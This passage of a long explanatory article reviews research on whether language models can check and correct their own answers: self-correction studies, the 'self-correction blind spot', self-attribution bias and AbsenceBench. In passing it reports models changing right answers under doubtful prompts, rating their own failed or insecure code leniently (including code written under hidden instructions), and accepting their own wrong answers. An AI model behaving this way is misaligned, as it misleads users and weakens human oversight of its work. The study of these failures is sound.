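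When the researchers asked about these false claims in new sessions, ChatGPT rejected 67% of them and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Every claim they checked this way was false, so the rates don't measure how often the models would reject a true claim.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested whether models could use this kind of recognition to improve their answers without help. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer and answered again. After two rounds of review, accuracy had fallen in every test:

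| Model | School mathematics, before | After | Commonsense questions, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 74.7% | 75.8% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 89.0% | 82.0% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5% | 90.0% | 84.0% | 83.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.0% | 36.5% | 64.0% | 36.5% |

GPT-3.5 kept its original answer to about three quarters of the mathematics problems. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to make a right answer wrong than to correct a wrong one.

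Some earlier studies reported large gains because they used the answer key to stop the review once the answer was right, so the model could never change a right answer to a wrong one. With this method, GPT-3.5's mathematics score rose to 84.3%.

In another study, the model had to write text that included certain words, and its instructions were better for the review than for the first answer. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the first prompt, the answers scored 81.8 before the review and 75.1 after it. Similarly, if the tester specifies only in the review prompt that footbridges count, a model that then adds them is responding to a clearer request, which shouldn't count as self-correction.

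Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed the research up to May 2024 and found no fair test in which prompting a model to review its own answers worked on general tasks. Reviews worked when the model had reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running a program, or had been trained on large amounts of feedback. Kamoi and colleagues conclude that models can usually revise an answer if they have good feedback, but have trouble producing that feedback themselves.

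They also found that a model's review of its own answer could work without outside help if the answer was unusually easy to check. Their example is a list of politicians born in New York, because the model can check each name separately. Checking each name helps find names that don't belong on the list, but not names that are missing.

### What "are you sure?" measures

The question "Are you sure?" adds no information about the subject, but it may suggest that the answer is wrong, since people often ask it when they have doubts. A model that then changes its answer may have found an error or may have responded only to the suggestion.

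To separate these explanations, the tester has to ask the same question about right answers. Suppose one model changes 60% of its wrong answers and 50% of its right ones, and another changes 20% of its wrong answers and 2% of its right ones. The first model changes three times the share of wrong answers, but it changes right ones almost as often, so a change by the second model is much better evidence of an error.

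The wording of a review prompt can greatly affect accuracy. Huang and colleagues tried several such prompts with Llama 2, which had solved 62% of the mathematics problems at first. After one review, its accuracy was 58.0% with a prompt to verify the answer and explain, but only 43.5% with a prompt to report any serious problems. The second prompt also included a statement that the answer could be correct or incorrect, so balanced wording is not enough to prevent unnecessary changes. On the commonsense questions, however, the second prompt did better, with 37.5% accuracy compared with 24.0% for the first.

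In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had models play Codenames, a game in which a player gives a one-word clue to lead a partner to certain words. When Claude Haiku 4.5 could reconsider its clues, it changed them in about 99% of turns, so its changes did not show which clues were bad. Its average score fell from 0.990 to 0.889.

Some answers would also change if the tester asked the question again without requesting a review. As a control, the tester can repeat the original question in a new session and count how many right answers turn wrong. The results may also depend on whether the model treats the answer as its own, a problem that *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) calls the "self-correction blind spot".

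### Which tasks gain and which lose

More recent results are better, though they vary widely by task. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested several correction methods on about 100 questions from each of seven datasets. In one method, the model writes and answers questions that check its own answer. Averaged across models, this raised accuracy on school mathematics from 86.46% to 92.23% but lowered it on commonsense questions from 79.96% to 78.54%. Another method, Reflexion, lowered five of six scores when the models used it without the outside tools it was designed for.

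The largest gains were on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where the checking questions raised average accuracy from 18.56% to 37.41%. But GPQA questions normally have four options, so random guessing would score 25%. The lower starting score suggests that something besides a lack of knowledge, perhaps the format of the answers, hurt the first attempt, and a second attempt may have fixed that.

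Tie and colleagues also measured how often the checking questions led Claude 3.5 Sonnet to correct wrong answers and to spoil right ones. They describe the spoiling rates as low, but when most answers are right, even low rates can cancel out the corrections. The last column below applies the earlier formula to their figures, assuming the rates hold for each whole set of questions.

| Questions | Accuracy before | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Expected change (points) |
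|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 32.3% | 31.6% | 8.1% | +18.8 |
| AQUA (mathematics) | 81.3% | 36.0% | 8.0% | +0.2 |
| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 88.3% | 52.1% | 6.7% | +0.2 |

Claude corrected over half of its wrong answers on HotpotQA, the highest rate of the three models, but its overall accuracy would barely have improved. Searching the web for evidence worked better overall than the checking questions. It corrected 47.1% of wrong answers and made 4.5% of right ones wrong, compared with 40.8% and 7.5% for the checking questions.

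Stav and colleagues tested five models, without outside feedback, on tasks where they expected a review to help. In SAT, a logic puzzle, the model must assign "true" or "false" to each variable in a formula so that the whole formula is true. A solution can be very hard to find but is easy to check. The other tasks in the table are BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning problems, and the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions.

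| Model and task | Before | After | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 93.6% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH with open answers | 28.8% | 31.9% | 14% | 24% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH with multiple choice | 35.0% | 34.5% | 20% | 38% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, HLE | 11.0% | 13.5% | 12% | 77% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, SAT | 97.0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
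| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH with open answers | 80.9% | 82.3% | 9% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH with multiple choice | 84.0% | 85.1% | 25% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, HLE | 34.2% | 35.4% | 16% | 27% |

The paper gives corrected and spoiled answers as shares of all questions. The table instead gives corrected answers as a share of those initially wrong, and spoiled answers as a share of those initially right, which makes the spoiling much easier to see. On HLE, Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 2.5 points but lost about three quarters of its right answers. Many of those were probably lucky guesses, since the model got so few questions right. Even so, a user who relied on one of them would have been worse off after the review.

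Reviews worked by far the best on the logic puzzles. No model changed more than 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong, and Mistral Large's accuracy rose from 35% to 65%. Across the problems in BBEH, gains also tended to be larger when answers were easier to check or needed more reasoning, though language models rated both traits. Reviews had little or no benefit on problems with neither trait, such as recommending a film.

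Checking a list can involve both kinds of task. If the user asks for words with a double letter, the model can check each entry against the rule, much as it checks an answer to a logic puzzle. Finding a bridge that crosses the wrong river in a list of bridges is more like answering an HLE question, because without a source the model can only compare the entry with what it remembers.

A review also uses extra computation, which may be better used in other ways. In an older test by Huang and colleagues, taking the most common of three separate answers raised GPT-3.5's mathematics score from 76.7% to 82.5%. With nine answers, the score reached 88.2%, while a debate among copies of the model that also used nine responses reached only 83.0%. Stav and colleagues didn't compare reviews with repeated answers, so taking the most common answer might produce some of the same gains.

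### Do stronger models correct fewer of their errors?

It seems natural to expect a stronger model to be better at correcting itself. Li found the reverse with three older models on 500 mathematics problems, although the evidence is weak:

| Model | Accuracy | Errors detected | Errors corrected | Corrected with a location hint | Corrected within three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 17 of 30 (57%) | 5 (17%) | 8 (27%) | 6 (20%) |
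| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.4% | 137 of 168 (82%) | 45 (27%) | 26 (15%) | 114 (68%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 15 of 148 (10%) | 43 (29%) | 19 (13%) | 90 (61%) |

DeepSeek made so few errors that correcting three more would have raised its main correction rate to GPT-3.5's, so the difference between the two rates could easily be due to chance.

Li proposes that stronger models make "deeper" errors, such as misunderstanding the problem, while weaker models make more arithmetic slips, which they can fix by checking. Calculation errors made up 62% of GPT-3.5's mistakes and 22% of DeepSeek's, though these figures are uncertain because the models classified their own errors. The idea is plausible because a strong model already solves most of the problems that a second attempt would fix, so its remaining errors tend to be difficult ones.

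Testers should measure detection and correction separately, as Claude 3 Haiku's results show. The model flagged only 10% of its errors when asked to judge its answers, but it corrected 29% when asked to check its work and provide a new solution if necessary. It may have reached some of the right answers by solving the problems again.

For the location hints, each model guessed where its own error was and then used that guess to try to correct the answer. GPT-3.5 and Claude did worse with the hints, but DeepSeek's corrections rose from five to eight, which contradicts Li's conclusion that the hints hurt all three models. Li did not score the guesses, so it's unclear whether GPT-3.5 and Claude did worse because their guesses were wrong or because pointing to a step kept them from rethinking the whole problem.

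The study also tested reviews only on wrong answers, so it could not measure how often a review flags a right answer as wrong or changes it to a wrong one. DeepSeek had 470 right answers, and changing six of them (1.3%) to wrong ones would have outweighed its five corrections. GPT-3.5 had 332 right answers, and the review could have spoiled up to 45 of them (13.6%) before doing more harm than good.

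### Planted errors and a model's own errors

Testers can plant errors to get more of them to test a strong model on, but planted errors may be easier to correct than the model's own. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the hidden reasoning of four open models, then let the models continue.

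In one example, a model's reasoning carried the mistake through to a final total of $20, but the model then gave the correct answer, $18. The three DeepSeek-R1 models in the study did this in 55–78% of cases on school mathematics problems. They openly corrected the mistake in their reasoning in less than 6% of cases. Qwen3-4B openly corrected it much more often, in 42.7% of cases on the same problems and 81.9% on harder ones.

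Phan and colleagues tested the models on newly written problems to check whether they had remembered the answers from training. They also hid the original question to check whether the models had ignored the faulty reasoning and solved the problem again. The models still recovered in both cases. The researchers also found a pattern in the models' activations that distinguished these recoveries from ordinary correct answers. Strengthening this pattern made the models better at identifying mistakes, and weakening it made them worse.

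But when the models' own reasoning produced a wrong result, they recovered and gave the right final answer at most about 11% of the time. A likely reason is that a model that can add 3 and 4 can easily detect a wrong sum, whereas its own errors tend to come from missing knowledge or a misunderstanding.

*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also found that open models, including those without special training in long reasoning, often correct errors inserted into their reasoning. Neither result is good evidence that a model will find its own mistakes. Testers who plant errors should also collect some of the model's real errors by scoring its answers against a key, and report the two detection rates separately.

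### When a model explains its error

Users who point out a mistake often ask the model why it happened. The reply may contain an admission and a convincing explanation, but neither shows that the model can avoid the same error next time.

In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) compared models' explanations with their performance in separate sessions. Three students aged 17, 28 and 45 had written short answers about happiness. The 17-year-old's was the most formal, and the 45-year-old's was about hockey tickets. Lee asked six models to match each answer to its writer's age and gender and state their confidence. After most of these sessions, Lee revealed the correct labels and asked the model what had led to its choices.

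The table shows accuracy and average confidence when the models had no information about where the texts came from. Random guessing would get a third of the labels right. The last column counts explanations that contained a word such as "stereotype" or "stereotyping", including some from sessions with extra information.

| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Explanations that mention stereotypes |
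|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 18 of 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 10 of 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 16 of 114 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 5 of 113 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 2 of 114 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 68 of 114 |

DeepSeek V4 had the lowest accuracy and the highest confidence, and 108 of its 114 explanations began by thanking the user. It also mentioned stereotypes far more often than the other models. Having more mistakes to explain doesn't fully explain this, since GPT-4o and Grok 4.5 also made many mistakes but hardly ever mentioned stereotypes.

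DeepSeek may have correctly identified the cause of its mistakes. In some explanations, it said it had treated enthusiasm for sports and a grammatical slip as signs of youth, which is consistent with its wrong answers. But identifying the cause didn't mean it could avoid the mistakes. In other sessions, Lee reminded the models that writers may adapt their style to their audience. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy rose from 63% to 84%, while DeepSeek's showed no detectable improvement.

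Each session started fresh, so DeepSeek couldn't learn from its earlier explanations, and the study can't show whether an explanation would help later in the same conversation. The study is also very small, with three texts on one topic in one language and no human results for comparison. Lee counted words in the explanations rather than judging their meaning, and a mention of stereotypes isn't always an admission. The study gives a useful example of an impressive explanation accompanying poor judgment, but it can't show how common this is.

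A tester can check a model's explanation for its errors by changing the supposed cause and seeing whether the errors change. Suppose a model explains that it left several footbridges off a list because it thought the user meant road bridges. The tester could run the original request ten times in new sessions, then ten more times with the words "including footbridges" added. If the explanation is right, footbridges should appear much more often with the added words. If the original request already produces most of the footbridges, or the added words make no difference, the model probably left them out for some other reason.

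## Auditing in the same conversation or as a separate reviewer

A user can ask a model to check a list in the same conversation, paste the list into a new session with the same model, or give it to another model. A new session removes the signs that the model wrote the list but gives the model no new information. Another model may have different information.

### Changing only the apparent author

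Suppose a tester plants two canal bridges in a list of river bridges and wants to know whether a model is more lenient with its own work. The tester can present the same list in four ways:

- as the model's own answer earlier in the conversation
- as something the user wrote
- in a new session, with no mention of an author
- in a new session, as the work of another model

A tester can place a list in the model's earlier turn even if the model never wrote it, because the tester's software supplies the text of all earlier turns. The original request, the list, the audit question and the reasoning level should stay the same in all four versions.

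The tester also needs clean lists to measure false alarms. Suppose the model flags 40% of the damaged lists when they appear to be its own and 60% when they appear in a new session. If its false alarms on clean lists also rise from 10% to 30%, net detection (the flag rate on damaged lists minus the false alarm rate) is 0.30 both times. The new session would then make the model more critical but no better at telling damaged lists from clean ones.

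### The self-correction blind spot

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Ken Tsui compared how often models reached the right answer after an error in their own turn and after the same error in a user's message. One of the simplest errors is giving "3" as the answer to 1 + 1. In one version, Tsui put the wrong answer in the model's turn and let the model continue writing. In the other, the user's message contained both the question and the wrong answer, and the model replied.

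The test used 286 simple slips like this one, 1,313 school mathematics solutions in which GPT-4.1 had inserted a mistake, and 448 solutions to harder problems with real mistakes by language models. Tsui defines the blind spot as:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Claude Sonnet 4 corrected 99.7% of the simple errors in the user's message but only 42.7% of those in its own turn, so its blind spot was 1 − 0.427/0.997, or 0.57. A blind spot of 0 would mean that it corrected errors equally often in both places.

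The average over 14 open models without reasoning was 64.5%, though individual results varied widely. On the simple slips, the blind spot was 18% for Qwen2.5-7B and 83% for Llama 3.1 8B. Tsui also tried adding the word "Wait" after the error in the model's turn. The table shows how often the 14 models reached the right answer:

| Where the error was | Simple slips | School mathematics | Harder problems |
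|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |
| Model's turn | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Model's turn, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |

"Wait" reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, and "But" and "However" reduced it by less. The models could therefore correct many of these errors but usually didn't unless prompted.

Every text in the test contained an error, so the results don't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer. Most users can't try the method, because few closed models let anyone write part of the model's turn. A user who types "Wait" in a chat puts it in the user's turn, which is closer to asking "Are you sure?"

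The test also differs from an audit because nobody asks the model to check its own turn. The model has to interrupt itself to correct an error there, whereas it can respond to an error in the user's message in a new turn. Tsui acknowledges that this design can't separate the effect of authorship from the effect of starting a new turn. The 64.5% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many errors a model would miss if a user asked it to review its list.

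### Where the blind spot may come from

Tsui attributes the blind spot mainly to training data. In five ordinary instruction-tuning datasets, the median example contained no correction words such as "Wait" or "However". In two datasets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of those datasets reduced its blind spot by 76%.

Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some did slightly better with errors in their own turn. The next table shows how often three models recovered from an error in their own turn, averaged over the three sets of problems:

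| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning off, with "Wait" | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32.8% | 85.6% | 87.6% |

Many current models reason before they answer, so the average for models without reasoning probably says little about them.

Tsui also found a pattern in the activations of two small models that depended on whose turn contained the error. Shifting Llama 3.1 8B's activations toward the pattern for the user's turn raised its accuracy on the school mathematics errors from 1.9% to 31.4%, while a random shift of the same size raised it only to 2.8%. "Wait" hardly changed this pattern, so it seems to work differently.

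In July 2026, Petrova and Vejsiu proposed a mathematical explanation in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*. They treat an error as a disturbance in the model's internal numbers and ask whether it grows or fades as the model keeps writing. They measure the disturbance's long-run growth with the spectral radius, ρ. By their account, the disturbance fades and the model can correct the error if ρ is below 1, but otherwise the disturbance persists and the model has a blind spot.

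The evidence comes from the paper's own experiments, which found ρ values of 1.31 and 1.22 for two models with blind spots above 60%, and 0.81 and 0.74 for two reasoning models with blind spots below 10%. These results fit the theory, but they can't establish the cause because they cover only four text models, which also differ in other ways.

The theory explains "Wait" less well. It gives a minimum strength for a correction word, (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), but Petrova and Vejsiu call this threshold "vacuous" when ρ is 1 or more, which is where they place the blind spot. They compare "Wait" with the threshold at ρ = 0.95, where their theory predicts no blind spot.

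### Errors the model made itself

Models often correct inserted errors more easily than their own, so Tsui also tested three small models on their own uncorrected errors in mathematics and factual questions. Because the models had left all these errors uncorrected, their accuracy in their own turn was zero by definition. When the same errors appeared in a user's message, the models reached the right answer only 4.3% to 10.8% of the time. For comparison, Llama 3.1 8B corrected 65.2% of the inserted school mathematics errors in a user's message, although those problems were generally easier.

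According to Tsui, these models had the knowledge to catch at least 4.3% to 10.8% of their own errors. But some of the corrections may have been luck, since a second attempt at a problem sometimes succeeds. Making the errors look like someone else's still left about 90% of them uncorrected. A user who pastes a list into a new session shouldn't expect the model to find most of the real mistakes in it.

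### How models rate their own work

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to write code to fix real software problems and rate how likely each fix was to be correct, on a scale of 0 to 10. A model gave its rating in the same response as the code, in its next turn, or in a new session where the code appeared in the user's message. The researchers tested the code to see which fixes worked.

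For GPT-5's code, they calculated the chance that a working fix would get a higher rating than a failed one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Who rated GPT-5's code | New session | Next turn | Same response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with the code in its own turn | – | 0.99 | 0.99 |

GPT-5 was worse at telling good code from bad when it rated the code in the same conversation where it had written it. It mostly raised its ratings of failed fixes, which would make a user more likely to accept bad code. In another test, hidden instructions had led the models to write insecure code. In one version, a model was five times as likely to approve this code when the code appeared to be its own.

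Claude was not misled when GPT-5's code appeared in Claude's turn. Across the ten models, the bias in rating code was strongest when the model had written the code itself. Tests that insert someone else's errors into a model's turn may therefore underestimate how lenient the model is with its own work.

Telling the model who wrote the code made little difference to its ratings. In new sessions, the researchers said that the model had written it, said that another model had, or didn't mention the author, and the average ratings were usually within half a point of each other. A user who wants a stricter audit is therefore better off moving the list to a new session, since claiming that someone else wrote it will probably have little effect.

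More reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias when Claude Sonnet 4 rated the harmfulness of its code. This is compatible with Tsui's finding that reasoning models have little or no blind spot, because correcting an inserted mistake while writing is a different task from rating a finished piece of code.

The results for written text were mixed. Khullar and colleagues had the models rate the harmfulness of essays the models had not written, with and without presenting the essays as the models' own. When the essays appeared to be their own, three of the ten models rated them more leniently, by up to 0.74 points, and the other seven rated them more strictly, by up to 2.42 points (Gemma 3 27B). When the models rated short stories, the shift toward leniency tended to be larger for stories they had written. Harmfulness is a matter of judgment, so these results may not carry over to factual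 errors in a list.

### Moving the review to a new session

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested whether a new session helps a model find particular errors. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, including one important omission. The same model then reviewed each text three times under each of four conditions, making 360 reviews in total.

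| Type of review | What the reviewer saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New session | The text only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session | The text and the conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| New session with the request | The text and the original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Second review in the same session | The conversation and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

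The first version of the paper, from March 2026, reported that auditing in a new session beat all three alternatives. But its statistical tests used only the first run, in which the new session had an F1 of 37.2%, compared with 25.7% for auditing in the same session. In the second run, auditing in the same session scored higher, at 28.6% to 25.0%.

Song later excluded the third run of the same-session review, because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Without that run, the new session's lead over a single review in the same session was only 1.5 points and could easily be chance (p = 0.26). Its lead over a second review in the same session remained statistically significant (p = 0.004). However, Claude reviewed the Korean texts in Korean in the same session and in English in the new one, which could have helped or hurt the new session's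 score.

The new session didn't help with omissions, finding 19% of them compared with 20% for a single review in the same session. It also produced about three findings per text that matched no planted error. Some of these may have been real faults that Song hadn't planted, and net detection can't be calculated without clean texts.

An audit of a list also can't fully copy the first condition, because the request defines what belongs on the list. A reviewer who sees 14 bridges but not the request can't know which river they are supposed to cross. The closest condition is the new session with the request, which had a lower F1 than the new session without it, though this difference may also be due to chance (p = 0.057).

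Song also used new sessions to check a draft of the paper. The first session found 15 errors, including numbers that differed between the abstract and the tables. A later session found that 7 of the 15 references had wrong or invented author names, which the first had missed. This is only an anecdote, but it shows that one new session can miss serious errors.

### Using another model

A later study, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), gave the same 30 texts to GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5.4's F1 did not differ significantly from Claude's in a new session. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest of the three, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

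Another model had the advantage of finding partly different errors. Two reviews by Claude in new sessions caught 42.7% of the planted errors, while one by Claude and one by another model caught 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from adding a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. These figures measure only recall, and a second review also adds false alarms for the user to check.

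Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested the same question on a larger scale in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, using 37 open models to solve problems and to check their own and each other's answers. They measured the gain from checking as the accuracy of the answers a reviewer accepted minus the accuracy of all the answers it saw. If 60% of all the answers are right and 75% of the accepted ones are right, the gain is 15 points. The gain was smallest when models checked their own answers, larger when they checked those of other models in their family, and largest when they checked those of models from other families.

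More accurate models were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, even though the reviewer saw only the problem and the answer, with no earlier conversation to reveal the author. A new session therefore doesn't make a model an independent reviewer. The gains may have been small partly because some models already check their work as they write. Qwen3 used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of its answers.

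*Verification Mirage* (2026) found a similar pattern in questions about medical images. Every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers, even after adjusting for how lenient each reviewer was and how convincing each model's errors were. The paper suggests that shared blind spots or a familiar style may contribute.

A different model is not a better reviewer if it is too weak. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 checked each other's solutions to difficult mathematics problems. Claude, the weakest of the three, labeled nearly every step as correct and missed the stronger models' errors. All three found errors more easily in Claude's solutions than in those of the other two.

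### How far models share errors

A second model can find the first model's errors only if it doesn't make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer. According to Song, this happened about 60% of the time on one leaderboard. Two models guessing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time.

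Agreement was higher between more accurate models and between models with shared characteristics. But one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer in 99.87% of the cases where both were wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

The overlap can be even higher in specialized subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, so the vote often discarded a right answer. This is another reason to look up names that appear on only one list instead of discarding them.

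*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) shows how little independent information extra opinions can add. It asked 15 small models to estimate quantities. The errors of two estimates had a correlation of 0.906 if they came from the same model and 0.591 if they came from different ones. If n estimates have errors with correlation r, averaging them is worth this many independent estimates:

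n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Thirty estimates as correlated as those from different models are equivalent to only about 1.65 independent estimates. If they are as correlated as those from a single model, they are equivalent to about 1.1. Using another model therefore helps, but much less than the number of estimates suggests. Unlike in the multiple-choice study, models from the same family did not make noticeably more similar errors than other pairs.

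These studies don't measure how often different models leave the same items off a list, and choosing an option or estimating a number is different from recalling names. Still, different models probably miss many of the same obscure bridges.

A newer version of the same model is harder to classify. It may have learned about more bridges, but its training data probably overlaps heavily with the old version's. Lu and colleagues count Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as separate families, so their results for other families include both newer versions and unrelated models.

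A user can test whether the newer version's audit is worth having by asking that version for its own list in a separate session. If that list contains every correct bridge the audit added, the newer version's knowledge is enough to explain the additions. The audit is more useful if it also finds bridges that the newer version leaves off its own lists in several attempts, or correctly removes names that the newer version would have included.

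## Testing whether a model notices missing items

In Song's experiment, moving the review to a new session didn't help Claude find planted omissions. Omissions are difficult for any reviewer to find, whoever wrote the list. A reviewer can spot a canal bridge on a list of river bridges by checking which water each entry crosses. To spot a missing bridge, the reviewer has to think of its name first, which the model failed to do when it wrote the list.

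### Why a reviewer can't certify that a list is complete

Chen and colleagues prove that even a reviewer with perfect judgment can't certify that a list is complete without knowing how many items belong on it or asking about every candidate left off it.

The first bridge list had 14 entries, 12 of them right. A reviewer can find the two wrong ones, both canal bridges, with 14 questions, one per entry. If the region has 200 bridges in all, ruling out omissions requires asking about each of the 186 that aren't on the list. Even if the reviewer asks about 185 of them and finds eight that belong, those answers don't show whether the last one belongs too.

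A reviewer who knows how many items a list should have can tell when to stop searching for missing ones. If 20 bridges cross the river and the list has 12, the reviewer can stop after finding eight more. A checklist of categories can also expose a gap, such as the absence of railway bridges. Neither the count nor the checklist supplies the missing names.

The reviewer could also ask about all 186 bridges, if someone has a register of the bridges in the region. For many requests, such as listing all the objections to a proposal, there is no register of candidates.

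Certifying that a list is complete is a demanding standard, though. A reviewer who has asked about 185 of the 186 bridges has good reason to think the list is nearly complete. A reviewer may also notice omissions, as most people would notice that Saturn is missing from a list of planets. Only experiments can show how often models notice such gaps.

### Finding deleted lines

The easiest version of the task gives the model the complete text along with the damaged one, so it doesn't have to remember anything. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models this way in *AbsenceBench*. They deleted about a tenth of the lines in a document, gave the model both versions and asked it to list only the missing lines. The 4,302 tests use three kinds of material:

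- poems of 100 to 1,000 lines, with the damaged copy presented as a student's recitation
- sequences of numbers in ascending, descending or random order
- code changes from GitHub, a site where programmers share and revise code, each with 10 to 200 changed lines

Fu and colleagues scored the answers by F1, because a model could get perfect recall by copying out the whole original. The table shows some of the scores, out of 100.

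| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning on | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning on | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off | 73.5 | 91.4 | 35.7 | 66.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning off | 79.3 | 85.2 | 26.2 | 63.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 42.0 |

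A simple program that compares the two versions could find every missing line, yet no model averaged more than 71.2, and none scored above 40.0 on the code changes. Reasoning raised Gemini's average by 7.6 points and Claude's by 2.7. It added about 8,000 tokens per test, while the two versions together averaged about 5,000. Fu and colleagues suspect that the models were rewriting the document in their reasoning to find the missing lines.

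A further test with three of the models varied the share of deleted lines from 0 to 50%. The models tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing, especially with poems and numbers. Fu and colleagues suggest that deletions are easier to list when several fall in a row, because the model can keep copying from the original until it reaches a line that is still there.

The scoring may also explain part of this pattern. A model that copied out the whole original would get an F1 of 0.67 if half the lines were missing, but only 0.18 if a tenth were. If the scoring doesn't explain all of it, audits may be least effective on lists that are almost complete.

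### Deleted lines compared with inserted ones

To test whether absence itself was the problem, Fu and colleagues also asked three models to find added lines. They inserted lines about Harry Potter into the poems and code changes, about as often as they had deleted lines.

| Model | Poems, inserted lines | Poems, deleted lines | Code, inserted lines | Code, deleted lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.5 | 32.8 | 86.2 | 29.0 |
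| GPT-4.1 mini | 99.5 | 30.2 | 92.1 | 31.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99.5 | 73.5 | 97.1 | 35.7 |

The average F1 was 56.9 points higher for insertions than for omissions. But this comparison exaggerates how much harder it is to notice missing lines than added ones, because the added lines were about Harry Potter, which made them stand out in a poem or a piece of code, and the prompts included their topic. A model could find them by topic without comparing the two versions. Inserting lines from similar poems would be a fairer test.

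Fu and colleagues propose that the difficulty comes from attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on other parts of its input. As the model processes a token, it compares a set of numbers representing the information it needs, called a query, with another set, called a key, for each token it can see. An inserted line has keys in the damaged copy that a query can match, but a deleted line has none there. To detect the deletion, the model would have to search the copy for each line of the original and find that one had no match.

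They tested this idea by putting a placeholder, the words "missing line", wherever they had deleted a line. Averaged over the three kinds of material, the scores rose considerably:

| Model | No placeholder | With placeholder |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 35.5 | 52.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2 | 62.1 |

A row of underlines also helped, though less. These results fit the attention explanation but are weak evidence for it, because the placeholders also reveal the number and location of the gaps. A model can use that information to find the same place in the original and copy the missing line. The same information would also help a person, whose attention works differently.

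Placeholders are also no use in a real audit because, as *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* points out, anyone who knew where to put them would already know where the gaps were.

### What newer models score

There seem to be no published AbsenceBench scores for models released in 2026. In June 2026, the benchmark's official page, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still gave results for only 14 models, with the same best average of 71.2.

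Running the benchmark on a current model should be fairly easy, since Fu and colleagues have published their code. In *Croissant Tasks*, Benjelloun, Martins Bianco and colleagues (2026) also had AI agents write new code for five published benchmarks, including AbsenceBench, from machine-readable descriptions, though they describe the work as an early test of feasibility. Until someone publishes scores for newer models, the results above are a poor guide to what those models can do.

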